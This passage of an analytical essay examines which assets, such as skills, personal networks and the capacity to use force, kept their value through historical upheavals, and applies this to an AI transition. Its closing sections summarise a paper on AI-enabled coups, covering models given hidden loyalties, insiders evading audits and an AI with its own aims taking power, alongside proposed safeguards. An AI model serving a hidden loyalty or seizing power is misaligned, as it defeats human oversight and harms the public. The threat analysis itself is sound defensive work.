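The other requirement is that somebody will later pay for the skill. In China, the income lead of the old elite's descendants grows steadily among people born after about 1960, who spent more of their careers under the market reforms. Soviet mines still needed engineers after Stalin, and Polish firms still needed graduates, even though the revolutions had changed who owned them.

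An AI transition would reverse this. An engineer's knowledge would be as good as ever, but it would lose value because a machine could apply it too. This would happen without anyone arresting the engineer or closing the university. Waiting for a better regime worked for the Chinese families after two generations, but it wouldn't help here, because a new government would have no reason to eliminate the knowledge of how to build the machine.

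### A wage capped by the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models how far pay would fall. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough compute, and that the amount of compute keeps growing. The quantity X of any kind of work that gets done is then

X = L + Q/α

Here L is the hours people put in, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute needed to replicate one hour of it. An hour from a person and α units of compute are interchangeable. No employer will pay more for the hour than those units cost, so the wage has a ceiling:

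wage ≤ price of compute × α

Suppose an accountant earns 60 an hour and a plumber earns 40. Replicating an hour of accountancy takes 50 units of compute, and replicating an hour of plumbing takes 400 because a machine has to work in tight spaces, such as under a sink. The table assumes that demand for both services stays the same, so each person earns the lower of the old wage and the ceiling.

| | Accountant | Plumber |
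|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling when compute costs 2 a unit** | 100 | 800 |
| **Hourly pay** | 60 | 40 |
| **Ceiling when compute costs 0.20 a unit** | 10 | 80 |
| **Hourly pay** | 10 | 40 |

At the higher price of compute, machines can do both jobs but cost too much, so neither wage changes. At the lower price, the accountant's wage falls by five-sixths and the plumber's stays the same. A better algorithm that needed a tenth of the compute would have the same effect as the price cut. Wages now depend on how much compute the work takes, regardless of how many years of training it requires. A family that responded to an upheaval as the Poles from Kresy did, by putting everything into its children's schooling, could leave them in the accountant's position.

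In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AI but stop rising with the economy. They don't fall to zero because compute always has other uses, so a person who saves some of it is worth paying. Today more machines usually make a worker more productive, but once compute can do all the essential work, a worker adds the same amount to output however many data centres there are.

Suppose all the world's workers together are equivalent to 100 units of compute, and data centres supply another 100. Workers then receive at most half of all income. If the data centres grow to 9,900 units, workers receive at most 1%, even though their wages haven't changed. As compute keeps growing, labour's share of income tends to zero. This may be fine for someone who wants to live comfortably, but someone whose influence came from being well paid would lose almost all of it.

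The model leaves the timing open. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those figures, all existing computers equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. This comparison is a poor guide to any single job, because software can keep accounts with far less computation than an accountant's brain uses. But it suggests that the ceiling would apply to different skills at very different times.

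Comparative advantage is the usual reason for expecting people to keep well-paid work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would alone. People could gain from trading with machines in the same way, unless the machines were better at everything by exactly the same proportion. The essay also accepts that wages could fall to zero. Restrepo agrees that there are gains from trade but does not accept that people would keep whole industries to themselves. People would be like a small country trading with a huge one, which may make both goods and set their prices.

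### Work that people want from a person

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, disputes the assumption that compute can replicate everything. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. If the customer is paying for a person, no amount of compute can supply the same thing, so α in Restrepo's notation is infinite and the ceiling disappears.

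Imas also expects this sector to grow. According to a summary of his essay *What Will Be Scarce?*, people spend a larger share of their income on human-made things as they get richer and ordinary goods get cheap. A household with an income of 100 might spend 20 on them. If its income triples and it spends 40% on them, it spends 120, six times as much, while the supply of people hasn't grown.

Restrepo anticipated the objection that people prefer humans in some roles, and thinks enough compute would overcome it. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over a tireless system as skilled as the world's best, or deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. He is surely right about the sick child, because parents want the child to get well. The therapist case is less clear, and the argument fails altogether for a wedding guest or a football team, since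 people don't go to a match to see goals scored as efficiently as possible.

If Imas is right, the skills that keep their value are those where the customer would feel cheated on learning that a machine had done the work. gijs, in *A serious consideration of what a post AGI economy and labor market might look like*, starts with care, much of education, and artists and performers, then adds chefs, tailors, baristas, coaches, bodyguards and even lawyers. The end of that list is doubtful, since some clients like having a lawyer to talk to but most care more about winning. Engineers, accountants, radiologists and most surgeons would get almost no protection, although theirs are the kinds of skill that served educated families best after the revolutions of the twentieth century.

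The demand may also be smaller than Imas expects. gijs reports an objection that people haven't spent much of their growing incomes on watching performers. Even if spending on relational work rose sixfold, former accountants would want to become coaches and baristas, and if six times as many people did the work, each would earn no more than before. Restrepo expects such crowding in work that machines leave to people, and in his model it is one reason that work pays less than the ceiling. Customers with money to spend would increasingly be the owners of compute, and the people serving them could not halt the economy by walking out.

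If customers pay only for the presence of a person, a professor's child has no advantage over a farm labourer's child, because about eight billion people can provide it. High pay would depend less on knowledge than on being known to customers, and would go to people they want by name, such as a famous singer, a trusted family doctor or an adviser who has known the client for thirty years.

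## Personal networks and political office

Being known by name can also help people who have nothing to sell. Soviet shops often ran out of meat or furniture because official prices were low, so people with plenty of roubles still couldn't buy them. To get scarce goods they relied on *blat*, which *Russia's Economy of Favours* (Ledeneva, 1998) describes as the use of informal contacts and personal networks to obtain what the state rationed.

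Suppose a Soviet butcher keeps back good meat for a dentist, who treats the butcher's children without a wait. Neither can give the other orders, so the arrangement rests on trust among equals. The dentist's sister is married to the official who allots flats, and at her request the official moves the dentist up the list. The dentist has access to the official, who holds an office, a post that carries the right to decide.

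Favours, access and office can each substitute for money. Among people who trust each other, a favour done today is a claim on a favour later. Access changes someone's place in the queue, and office lets its holder set the order of the queue. But they fail for different reasons. The dentist loses access if the brother-in-law is sacked, and the brother-in-law loses his office if the state abolishes the housing department. In both cases, the butcher still supplies meat in exchange for favours.

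It would stop if the butcher no longer needed a dentist. Say each favour costs the giver 10 and is worth 50 to the receiver, and each does the other one favour a year. Someone who stops giving saves 10 now but loses a net 40 in every later year. If next year's benefits count for a fraction δ of this year's, the arrangement holds as long as

10 ≤ 40δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.2

So even quite impatient people will keep their promises. But if the butcher finds another way to get his children's teeth fixed, the right-hand side is no longer positive for him, and he will keep supplying meat only out of affection or habit.

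### Slaveholding families after the Civil War

The American South offers the best evidence on whether ties among equals can survive the loss of a fortune. In 1860 about a fifth of white Southern households owned enslaved people, who accounted for about half of Southern wealth. Emancipation ended that ownership, almost everywhere without compensation, but most landowners kept their land. By 1870 wealth at the 90th percentile of white Southern households had fallen by 75%.

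Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, used census records to compare families that had been equally rich in 1860, some with more of their wealth in enslaved people and others with more in land, livestock or a business. They matched men across censuses by name, age and state of birth, and followed about 200,000 household heads to 1870, 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940. However, they could find only about one man in five from one census to the next.

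Identifying slaveholders was harder because the census listed them on a separate form and many names were too common to match. Ager and colleagues therefore also used surnames. If the Barksdales in a county typically owned more people than the Bentleys did, a rich Barksdale was more likely to have been a slaveholder than an equally rich Bentley.

This comparison understates the wealth gap between slaveholders and others, because not every Barksdale owned slaves and some Bentleys did. Near the top of the wealth distribution, 40% of men with slaveholder surnames matched the separate form, against 20% of the others. Matching finds only about half of slaveholders, so the real shares were probably closer to 80% and 40%. In 1870 the men with slaveholder surnames had 15% less wealth than the others. If a gap of 40 percentage points in slaveholding goes with 15% less wealth, a gap of 100 points implies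 about 38% less.

The exact loss is uncertain. In the American Economic Association's 2021 interview *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War*, Boustan put the extra loss at around 20% for slaveholders in general and 50 to 70% for the largest slaveholders.

By 1900 the sons had caught up. Inheriting half of their fathers' extra loss would have left them 5 to 8% poorer than the sons of comparable families, and the estimates mostly rule out a gap that large. In the 2019 version, the sons of the richest slaveholders were 5 to 15% ahead. The grandsons of likely slaveholders were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to have attended high school and 2 to 5 points more likely to have a white-collar job, but their recorded wages were no higher. In the more modest American Economic Review version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) write that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and that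 the grandsons caught up.

The 1900 census didn't ask about wealth, so these estimates of the sons' wealth come from their occupations and where they lived. A planter's son with a respectable job but no savings would look as if he had recovered.

The sons had also caught up only with other Southerners. In 1870 even Southern families who had probably owned no slaves had at least 50% less wealth than Northern families who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of the Southern fathers' loss relative to the North remained among their sons in 1900, and about a tenth among their grandsons in 1940. Whatever restored these families' rank within the South protected them much less from the region's decline.

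### Marriage, credit and other explanations

In rural China, what parents taught at home may explain much of the old elite's recovery, but Ager and colleagues doubt that skills explain the recovery of slaveholders' sons. Their results hold when they compare people who share a surname, and so perhaps some ancestry, which is evidence against the idea that slaveholders were abler and had abler children. Slaveholders' sons also recovered in cities, where many of the comparison families had been merchants and manufacturers. Those families presumably knew about business too, so an advantage in business skill seems unlikely to explain the recovery there.

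The recovery of slaveholders' sons does not seem to come from any skill they had learned in managing farm labour. That skill was still useful once freed people were working the land as sharecroppers, but it should have helped most on large cotton plantations, and the sons of small slaveholders and sons in counties that grew little cotton recovered too. Family size doesn't explain the recovery either, since slaveholders' families had almost exactly as many children as the others.

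That leaves connections, which would have been valuable because credit was scarce after the Civil War. Before the war, Southerners had borrowed heavily against enslaved people. In a collection of more than 8,000 mortgages from three states, those with enslaved people as collateral raised 63% of the capital. Emancipation destroyed that collateral and most of the credit market with it. A young man who wanted to open a shop or invest in a textile mill then needed a relative with money, and one from a former slaveholding family was more likely than most to have one.

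Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, especially ones that had lost less. In 1860, their wives' families had been 5 to 10% richer than the families of comparable men's wives, and they were still slightly richer in 1870. Local histories provide similar evidence. In North Carolina, more than 60% of the owners in the growing textile industry came from prominent planter or farming families. Edward Copelan of Greene County, Georgia, whose family had lost much of its wealth, left farming to work as a clerk and eventually became a successful merchant.

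The evidence on marriage is weaker than it sounds. Ager and colleagues couldn't observe most wives' fathers, so they estimated the fathers' wealth from the wives' first names, ages and states of birth. The differences are also small, at 1 to 2 percentage points in the share of the father-in-law's estate that was likely to include slaves. In an older study of 254 Southern industrialists, about 80% came from families that had not owned slaves. The comparison families were also rich and had well-placed friends. The American Economic Review version says only that marriage networks "may have aided" the recovery, which seems about right.

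Planters also lobbied together for laws that gave landowners first claim on tenants' crops and made it harder for freed people to leave for a better employer. Some enlisted the Ku Klux Klan to terrorise Black workers. Planters' connections could help a son get a loan and also change the terms on which everyone else worked. The study can't separate these two effects.

### From Soviet office to private fortune

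When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, many officials had no legal title to anything valuable, but they controlled ministries, banks and factories that would soon be privatized. Researchers disagree about how much this control helped them. Some argue that officials turned their positions into property, a view known as nomenklatura capitalism after the Communist Party's system of privileged posts. Others give more weight to education, or to the entrepreneurship of outsiders whom the old system had held back.

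*Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* (Braguinsky, 2009) followed the careers of 296 leading business figures of the 1990s, drawn mostly from Russian rankings and supplemented with partners and hidden owners who came to light later. The sample included 132 insiders. Sixty of them had already been running the business that later made them prominent, 58 had been senior politicians or officials, and 14 were relatives or long-time colleagues of such people. The other 164 business figures were outsiders.

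| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Average age in 1995** | 48 | 38 |
| **Went to an elite college** | 30% | 46% |
| **Studied something closely related to their business** | 61% | 19% |
| **First succeeded in finance** | 31% | 49% |
| **First succeeded in energy** | 31% | 14% |

Insiders mostly took over what they already ran. Vagit Alekperov, a first deputy minister for oil and gas, came to lead the oil company Lukoil. Outsiders more often started something new, such as a bank, in a field they had never studied. About 23% of outsiders were Jewish, compared with 2% of insiders, a gap Braguinsky links to Soviet discrimination. A network of officials had kept out capable people, and quite a few of those people got rich once the network lost power.

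The figures partly support both sides of the dispute. Most of the tycoons were outsiders, but outsiders also made up far more of the population. If we assume that officials and their close associates were 1% of adults, each of them was about 80 times as likely as anyone else to become a tycoon, though most officials never did. The two groups differed less in education, since about 95% of all 296 tycoons had been to college. In *Oligarchs, Political Ties and Nomenklatura Capitalism*, Marandici (2024) studies the very rich across the former Soviet republics and finds partial support for the view that officials turned their positions into wealth, with distinct regional patterns. How often they did so may therefore depend on the country.

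In Russia, new ties soon mattered more than old ones. President Boris Yeltsin, deeply unpopular before the 1996 election, turned to business leaders, who paid for a huge media campaign. Once re-elected, he rewarded them with state assets and appointments. Braguinsky checked the 296 names against lists of people Yeltsin had officially thanked, added close partners and relatives, and counted 78 active supporters. Experts rated these supporters about 23% more influential than other tycoons in 1996. They rated outsiders at most 13% above insiders, and only for a couple of years.

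Yeltsin's gratitude probably doesn't explain all of the 23% advantage. His campaign had good reason to approach people who were already influential. The experts also judged political influence as well as wealth, so friendship with the president could raise a rating by itself. The advantage had shrunk by roughly half by 1998 and 1999, while Yeltsin was still in office.

### What happened when the patron left

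Between 1995 and 2006, 130 of the 296 lost control of their businesses against their will, which is nearly half of them, or about 5% a year. Under Yeltsin, most of those who lost businesses were insiders, and their assets often went to outsiders with better political connections. Braguinsky finds no clear sign that supporting Yeltsin protected anyone from losing a business, even while he was president, although supporters who did lose one seem to have been less likely to also face arrest, exile or violence.

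Ties to Yeltsin stopped helping after Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. If anything, Yeltsin's old supporters were now more likely than others to lose their businesses, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Among people who lost a business, the share who then suffered a worse punishment rose from about a fifth under Yeltsin to more than half under Putin.

Some of Yeltsin's backers had made themselves easy targets for the next president's prosecutors, who could use their tax returns against them. Outsiders who had backed Yeltsin reported about 90% less income to the tax office than insiders who hadn't. One owner of a giant oil company declared $1,220 from it for 1999. With an ally in the Kremlin, such people may have felt little need to keep their returns in order.

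Political ties can lose their value quickly, as they did in Egypt when Hosni Mubarak resigned as president in February 2011 after weeks of protest. In *The Power of the Street*, Acemoglu, Hassan and Tahoun (2017) studied 177 firms on the Egyptian stock exchange. They classified 22 as connected to Mubarak's party because a board member or large shareholder appeared on a list of 6,000 prominent party members that activists had put online.

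The exchange closed during the protests and reopened in late March. Over nine trading days, from the first big demonstration to the end of the first week after reopening, the market fell by about 20%. The connected firms did about 13 percentage points worse than firms with no known connections, after adjusting for size, debt, industry and sensitivity to unrest. This extra loss came to about $2.8 billion. Because there were so few connected firms, the true gap could be between about 4 and 23 points. No such gap appeared in similar periods before the protests or around other political shocks in 2010.

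Later events followed the same pattern. Shares in firms that the army partly owned rose about 8% relative to other firms' shares when soldiers cleared protesters from Tahrir Square in 2011, and fell about 2% when protesters retook it. When 500,000 people gathered in the square, firms tied to whoever was in power typically lost 0.8%, while firms tied to rival groups did not noticeably gain. Investors seem to have expected protest to reduce favouritism in general, not just redirect it to other firms. However, share prices reflect only what investors expected, and some of the "unconnected" firms may have hidden their ties.

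The connected firms also kept most of their value after the 13% loss, because they still had factories, staff and customers. A fixer whose only asset is access to a minister loses that asset when the minister leaves office.

Southern families had an advantage here because they would still have contacts if any one person lost power. Suppose each useful contact has a 5% chance a year of losing power, the rate at which Russian tycoons lost their businesses. Someone with one contact has a 46% chance of having none after twelve years. For someone with ten contacts whose risks are independent, the chance is about 1 in 2,400. But if all ten owe their posts to the same president, they may lose power together, and the chance of having none rises back to near 46%.

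### Connections as a safer holding than money

In an online discussion about preparing for advanced AI, one participant ranked social connections above money. Money is useful only where things are for sale. Savings might buy very little in a command economy, where a planner decides who gets what, or in a world where the people running an AI project reward their friends, but a well-placed friend could still help. Connections would also have some value in any future with people in it, including one where nobody works and people compete mainly for status. Friends also make life better in the meantime, more than financial investments do.

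The same participant thinks a command economy is possible but not the most likely outcome, because many separate owners who trade with each other will still want prices. This does little to weaken the case for connections, which is that they help in more kinds of future, including market economies.

A more serious problem is that "connections" can mean trust, access or office. Most people's connections are friends and relatives who have no say over computing time or energy. They could share a house or look after a sick parent, which may matter a great deal if incomes collapse, but in a command economy they could not get anyone a larger allocation. Access to whoever gives the commands would help, but very few people can have it. If the head of an AI laboratory has time to consider requests from 200 people, only 200 people have access, however many others seek it. Building connections may therefore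 be good advice for one person but useless as general advice.

Boustan has tried applying the Southern findings to Silicon Valley, though she warns that one would have to be "really heroic" to do so. She suggests that if a shock wiped out half the wealth created there in recent decades, the families would still be connected by marriage and college, and those who lost the most could turn to those who lost less.

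Southern slaveholders' relatives supplied start-up capital and jobs, but after an AI transition relatives might be able to supply only the capital. A cousin who still owned shares or data centres could keep lending, perhaps in computing time instead of dollars, but one who could once have offered a job as a clerk would have no job to offer if machines did that work. Families with a few members who own scarce assets could therefore recover much as the slaveholders did, while families who know only well-paid professionals could find that everyone they know needs help at the same time.

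### If AI replaces the people in between

Much *blat* probably depended on people in low positions, like the butcher, who controlled a counter, a list or a rubber stamp. AI could replace many of these people. Suppose 1,000 clerks decide which clinics, firms and schools get computing time, and each can quietly favour 20 acquaintances. Then 20,000 people have a useful connection. If an AI system instead ranks the applications by written rules and records every exception, the clerks' acquaintances lose their advantage. The five people who write the rules can still do favours, but if they also have 20 acquaintances each, only 100 people have a useful connection.

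Those 100 connections would be worth more than before. They might also be more reliable, because a rule-writer could set the system to give a friend priority every time, with no need for reminders or gifts. A public record of exceptions would make such favours riskier, but only if somebody could read it and object.

Formal office could lose its power in a similar way. An official who signs whatever the system recommends has a title and a salary, but no real influence unless the official can refuse to sign without being overruled. As long as the law requires a person to approve a decision, personal ties to that person remain useful for influencing it.

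Whether a laboratory's leader or a minister would keep doing favours depends partly on what they still need from others. Yeltsin rewarded business leaders because he was about to lose and they had money and influence over the media. A leader with AI systems to run a campaign, write the laws and manage the budget might need far fewer allies, and so have less reason to do favours.

Family ties may hold up better, since people often help relatives without expecting much back. Yeltsin's son-in-law, for example, chaired the airline Aeroflot. Leaders who didn't fully trust their AI systems, or who worried about faked messages and voices, might also want people around them whom they had known for years. Allies with votes on a company's board or in a parliament would be useful as long as those votes counted. But an acquaintance from a conference, or a former colleague who can no longer do anything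 the leader needs, has much less to rely on.

The leader could also lose power. A board can dismiss a laboratory's chief executive, a rival can overtake the laboratory, and a new government can bring in its own people. Someone who relied only on knowing one chief executive would then lose the influence that connection gave them.

People who rely on a patron can protect themselves by exchanging the tie for something else while the patron can still help, as Soviet managers did when they became owners. A friend of a laboratory's leader might ask for shares, a post or a long contract for computing time. Russia's experience suggests that this works for a while, but that gains made through favour are easy to take away when the favour ends. A contract would be safer if a court would enforce it against the leader's successor, but many of the Russian tycoons had no court they could rely on to do this.

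## The capacity to use force

Owners who can't rely on a court can pay someone to frighten the other side, as many small Russian firms did in the 1990s. In eastern Congo, armed groups went on to govern whole villages. Force can take or defend anything else a person owns or controls, which can make it valuable when money fails, but a commander needs people who obey, and they want food, pay and a reason to fight.

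### From protection money to shares in Russia

Protection rackets spread through Soviet cities in 1987 and 1988 as small private businesses multiplied. Volkov (1998), in *Who Is Strong When the State Is Weak*, used interviews with business people, police and gang members to explain why the businesses paid. The police didn't think traders deserved protection, and the courts couldn't enforce debts. Many traders also avoided the police because their money came from illegal deals.

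Volkov describes three stages, using the gangs' own words. A gang first "gets" cash from a business in return for keeping other gangs away. Next it "controls" the business by installing a bookkeeper, overseeing important deals and taking a fixed share of the profit, usually 20 to 30%. Finally it "holds a share" after investing its own money and placing a representative on the board, and it may take up to half the profit. For an owner with a profit of 100, giving up 25 made sense if unpaid bills and rival gangs would otherwise have cost 40.

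An established gang could often collect without hurting anyone. Before signing a contract, firms asked each other "whom do you work with?", and their enforcers met to guarantee the deal. A gang's name worked like a trademark, which its leader licensed to smaller crews for a share of their takings. The leader could keep collecting from prison or abroad. Volkov describes a young man who killed the manager of a St Petersburg airport for $500 and the right to say he belonged to a well-known gang.

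From 1992, former police and KGB officers in Russia could legally sell protection and debt recovery, as gangs already did. By the end of 1997 the country had about 10,200 registered protection and detective agencies, employing some 140,600 people. They charged 15 to 40% of a debt to recover it, while gangs took half. The Interior Ministry claimed in 1994 that up to three-quarters of businesses paid illegal protection money, but Volkov trusts a 1996–97 survey more. It found that 53% of entrepreneurs said they paid regularly for protection, some of them to legal agencies.

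### Taxing a mine in Congo

In eastern Congo, the central government lost control of large areas during the 1990s, and armed groups had more opportunity to build something like a state. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) studied when they chose to do so. Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, helping people who knew the local history reconstruct who had controlled the village and its mines each year since 1995 and what they had taxed. They also interviewed six to eight households per village and used the answers to correct these accounts. The data cover 411 mines.

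Two sudden price rises, neither caused by armed groups in Congo, made the comparison possible. In 2000 electronics suppliers rushed to buy coltan, a mineral used in Sony's new PlayStation 2, and the price jumped from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006 and by 2012 cost up to six times as much as before.

A coltan miner digs up about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in bags weighing up to 75 kilograms. An armed man on the road can see every bag and take a share. A gold miner finds at most ten grams on a typical day and can hide or even swallow it. An armed group that wants income from gold therefore has to tax something else. It can charge miners for permission to work, or move to the village where their families spend the money and tax that spending.

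Sánchez de la Sierra estimates the effect of prices with an equation of this form:

Y = α + β + γ₁ · C · ln(coltan price) + γ₂ · G · ln(gold price) + error

Y is 1 if, for example, an armed group controls a given place in a given year, and 0 if not. C is 1 if the place has coltan, and G is 1 if it has gold. α accounts for everything permanent about the place, and β accounts for everything that affected all places in that year. Because prices enter as logarithms, a sixfold price rise changes the probability by γ × ln 6, or 1.79γ. For control of a coltan mine, γ is 0.07, so the probability rises by about 13 percentage points.

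| Effect of a sixfold price rise on the chance that... | Coltan | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| **one armed group controls the mine** | Up 13 points | No clear effect |
| **a group taxes minerals leaving the mine** | Up 11 points | No clear effect |
| **one armed group controls the village** | No clear effect | Up 22 points |
| **a group provides security in the village** | No clear effect | Up 27 points |
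| **someone attacks the area** | Up 36 points | No clear effect |

The coltan effect came mainly from mines near an airstrip, because traders flew the mineral out. The last row shows that groups fought over coltan before any of them settled down to tax it.

Economists call an armed group that stays and taxes a "stationary bandit". It has reason to limit what it takes only while it expects to stay. A group that expects to be driven out soon does better by taking everything. In *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues found this in Congo. After an international military operation permanently stopped some groups from taxing their villages, those groups came back and violently robbed the same villages.

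Taxing people takes more organisation than taxing bags of ore. One Congolese group, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in September 2017. It controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults, about 16 for each member. It held a census in each village, sold mining permits, collected food from farmers every week and charged businesses 10% of their turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the official one. It punished theft and tax evasion, and had an anthem. Across the sample, higher gold prices made groups more likely to run a tax office in the village, while higher coltan prices made them less likely to, because the mine was an easier source of income.

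Some of these groups acquired real authority. When households were asked about armed groups that had controlled their village, they called village militias legitimate in 75% of cases, units of the Congolese army (which ran illegal rackets of their own) in 69%, and groups from outside the area in only 17%. Cattle purchases, weddings and new arrivals suggest that villagers were better off under militias or army units than with no armed group in charge, but no better off under outside groups. Armed groups presumably preferred villages that were already doing well, which could explain this pattern. When Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace agreement to get around this problem, he still found a benefit from militias.

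The contrast between coltan and gold is less clean than it appears in the table. Army units were absent during the coltan boom and common during the gold boom, and excluding them weakens the gold effect. Part of the difference may therefore come from which armed groups were present, though there seems to be little reason for any group to set up a customs post for gold, since miners can hide it by swallowing it.

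### What became of the armed groups

The Russian gangs mostly stopped selling protection. For *Threats to Property Rights in Russia* (2012), Gans-Morse surveyed 301 firms in eight cities in 2010 and compared their answers with those from earlier surveys.

| | 1990s | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers who had faced threats or violence "sometimes" or "often"** | About 40% (1997) | Under 5% (2010) |
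| **Small businesses in contact with rackets** | Over 40% of shops in six months (1996) | Under 8% in three years (2010) |
| **Business people murdered in central Russia** | 217 (1997) | 33 (2005) |

The samples differ, and firms that suffered most from gangs may have closed before anyone could survey them. Gans-Morse acknowledges this survivorship bias but thinks the fall is too large for the bias to explain. The murder figures also suggest that the fall was real.

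The rackets began to decline before the state had recovered much. Attempts on the lives of top criminals peaked in 1994 and the number of gangs peaked in 1995, as stronger gangs drove out weaker ones. The surviving leaders wanted order because they now had businesses to run. St Petersburg's Tambov gang, which a few students had founded in the late 1980s, came to own the largest stake in a company that dominated the region's petrol market. Its leaders had used force to get property that was by then worth more to them than the force itself.

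Later the courts took over much of what gangs had done. Firms brought about 13,000 cases against the tax authorities in 2000 and more than 50,000 in 2008, and they won over 70% of such cases in the late 2000s. But officials had become the main threat to property. Some seized companies' assets for themselves, and others arrested business people for rivals who paid them. The capacity to use force still gave people power in Russia, but it had largely passed from gangs to officials. A gang leader in 1993 could not have counted on keeping that power, or even on surviving.

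Congolese fighters were more often able to keep their position by joining the national army. Under the 2003 agreement, the largest outside group and the main militias promised to leave the east, and by 2005 they had left most of the places they had controlled. Many of their men kept their old chains of command within the army and went on collecting illegal taxes from gold mines.

### Armies that need money

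A currency collapse can weaken an army through the payroll. Suppose prices rise by 50% a month. If a soldier's pay arrives two months late, it buys 44% of what it would have bought on time. Inflation also gives officers a reason to pay late, because an officer who keeps the payroll in dollars for a month, then hands over the promised sum in local money, can pocket a third of it.

Nationalist China is the usual example of a government that lost both its currency and its army. According to the Nassau Institute's *China's Great Inflation Helped Bring Communists to Power*, a dollar cost 3.41 yuan in June 1937 and 1,222 at the end of 1945. By May 1949 it cost more than 23 million, even though the government had introduced a new currency, the gold yuan, in August 1948. Chiculture's *Hyperinflation and Economic Collapse* reports that the government made people exchange their gold for gold yuan.

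China's Nationalist government tried to hold the gold yuan's value by force. *The Collapse of Fabi and the Gold Yuan Reform Disaster* (Coble, 2023) describes how President Chiang Kai-shek relied on his son, Jiang Jingguo, who began a "reign of terror" in Shanghai and alienated leading capitalists and bankers. Prices still rose, and the government abandoned price controls at the start of November, less than three months after launching the currency. Even police who can close a shop for overcharging can't easily make farmers and wholesalers keep supplying it at a loss.

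It is harder to say how much this contributed to the military defeat. Tooze, in *Chartbook Newsletter #26*, calls the economic disaster one of the main forces behind the Communist victory and describes widespread anger at hyperinflation. The Nassau Institute essay also blames inflation but warns against treating it as the only cause, since the Nationalists were dictatorial, corrupt and often ruthless. The war also fueled inflation, as military spending drove the government to issue more money and Communist victories then made the inflation worse.

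Public anger is also different from soldiers going unpaid. The Nationalists lost Manchuria by early November 1948, just as the price controls were ending, so the gold yuan's final collapse can't explain that defeat. But the old currency had been failing for years and may already have made army pay nearly worthless. At Changchun, part of the Nationalist garrison changed sides in October after a siege of several months. Those men were starving because the enemy had surrounded the city, so a sound currency would not have fed them.

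Inflation plausibly weakened the Nationalist army, but it is much less certain that it dissolved the army without a comparison of units in similar military positions whose pay had lost different amounts of value. The Communists' soldiers served mostly for food, clothing and a small allowance, and many of their families had received land. The NDC-R likewise collected a weekly food tax, which it called the "military ration". An army that collects its own food can survive a currency collapse much better than one that has to buy it, as long as the soldiers have some reason to stay.

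### Ruling with fewer people

Machines don't ask for wages or wonder whether a cause is just. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could therefore let a small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to take or keep power today needs many other people. Soldiers have to fight and civil servants have to carry out orders, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails.
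2. AI systems will surpass the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.
3. A leader could then use AI systems in place of people who might refuse.
4. Those systems might serve the leader and not the law. Their makers could openly build them to be loyal to the head of an institution, someone could hide a loyalty in them, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.
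5. The leader of an AI company, a head of state or a senior officer could therefore take power without the broad cooperation that coups have needed until now.

Much history supports the first premise. *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators rely on others to maintain their power. Plans that need more people are also harder to keep secret. If an illegal plan needs 50 people and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and warning someone, the chance that nobody does is about 8%, compared with about 77% if the plan needs only five people.

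The second premise is no longer purely speculative for cyber offence, since the hacking ability of one of Anthropic's models alarmed the US government in 2026. The third premise is further from being true, at least for armies. Software can draft orders and process permits, but controlling a street without soldiers takes robots or drones, which for now people build and repair. Civil servants may therefore lose their power to refuse well before soldiers do.

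The fourth premise matters most, because copies of an AI system behave much more alike than people do. A thousand soldiers will probably include some who won't fire on a crowd, whereas a thousand copies of one model could all obey or all refuse. If a model's makers had trained it to refuse illegal orders, and nobody could quietly undo that training, the model might be a better check on a ruler than soldiers are. The outcome therefore depends on who controls the model's training and instructions, and on whether anyone else can inspect them.

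### Objections and safeguards

Rulers with automated forces would still depend on the technicians who supply electricity, spare parts and chips, and those technicians could refuse. This would limit rulers in the early stages, but a few hundred well-paid technicians are easier to watch than an army of conscripts, and AI might eventually do their work too.

A parliament, a court or a competing laboratory could also use its own AI to detect a plot, and other countries could threaten to intervene. This would be good protection while several companies have models of similar strength, but weak if one company pulled far ahead or a government kept the best models for itself.

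Evidence from Congo counts against a third objection, that nobody can rule for long without some public acceptance. Villagers considered outside groups legitimate least often, yet these groups accounted for 37% of the episodes in which an armed group controlled a village. Many of them stayed in control until a peace agreement removed them.

The plotters might also lose control of their own AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out and couldn't easily use people to keep the AI in check. An AI with aims of its own could then take power. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes the attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

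Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Buying from several suppliers seems the most robust of these measures. It is like keeping regiments under separate commanders, because a loyalty hidden in one company's model probably wouldn't be in another's. Audits are useful only if auditors can find what a skilled insider has hidden, and internal rules are weakest against the person in charge of enforcing them. Sharing AI systems is also risky, because a system that could help one person seize power could also help many people attack a hospital's computers.

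### The US government and Anthropic in 2026

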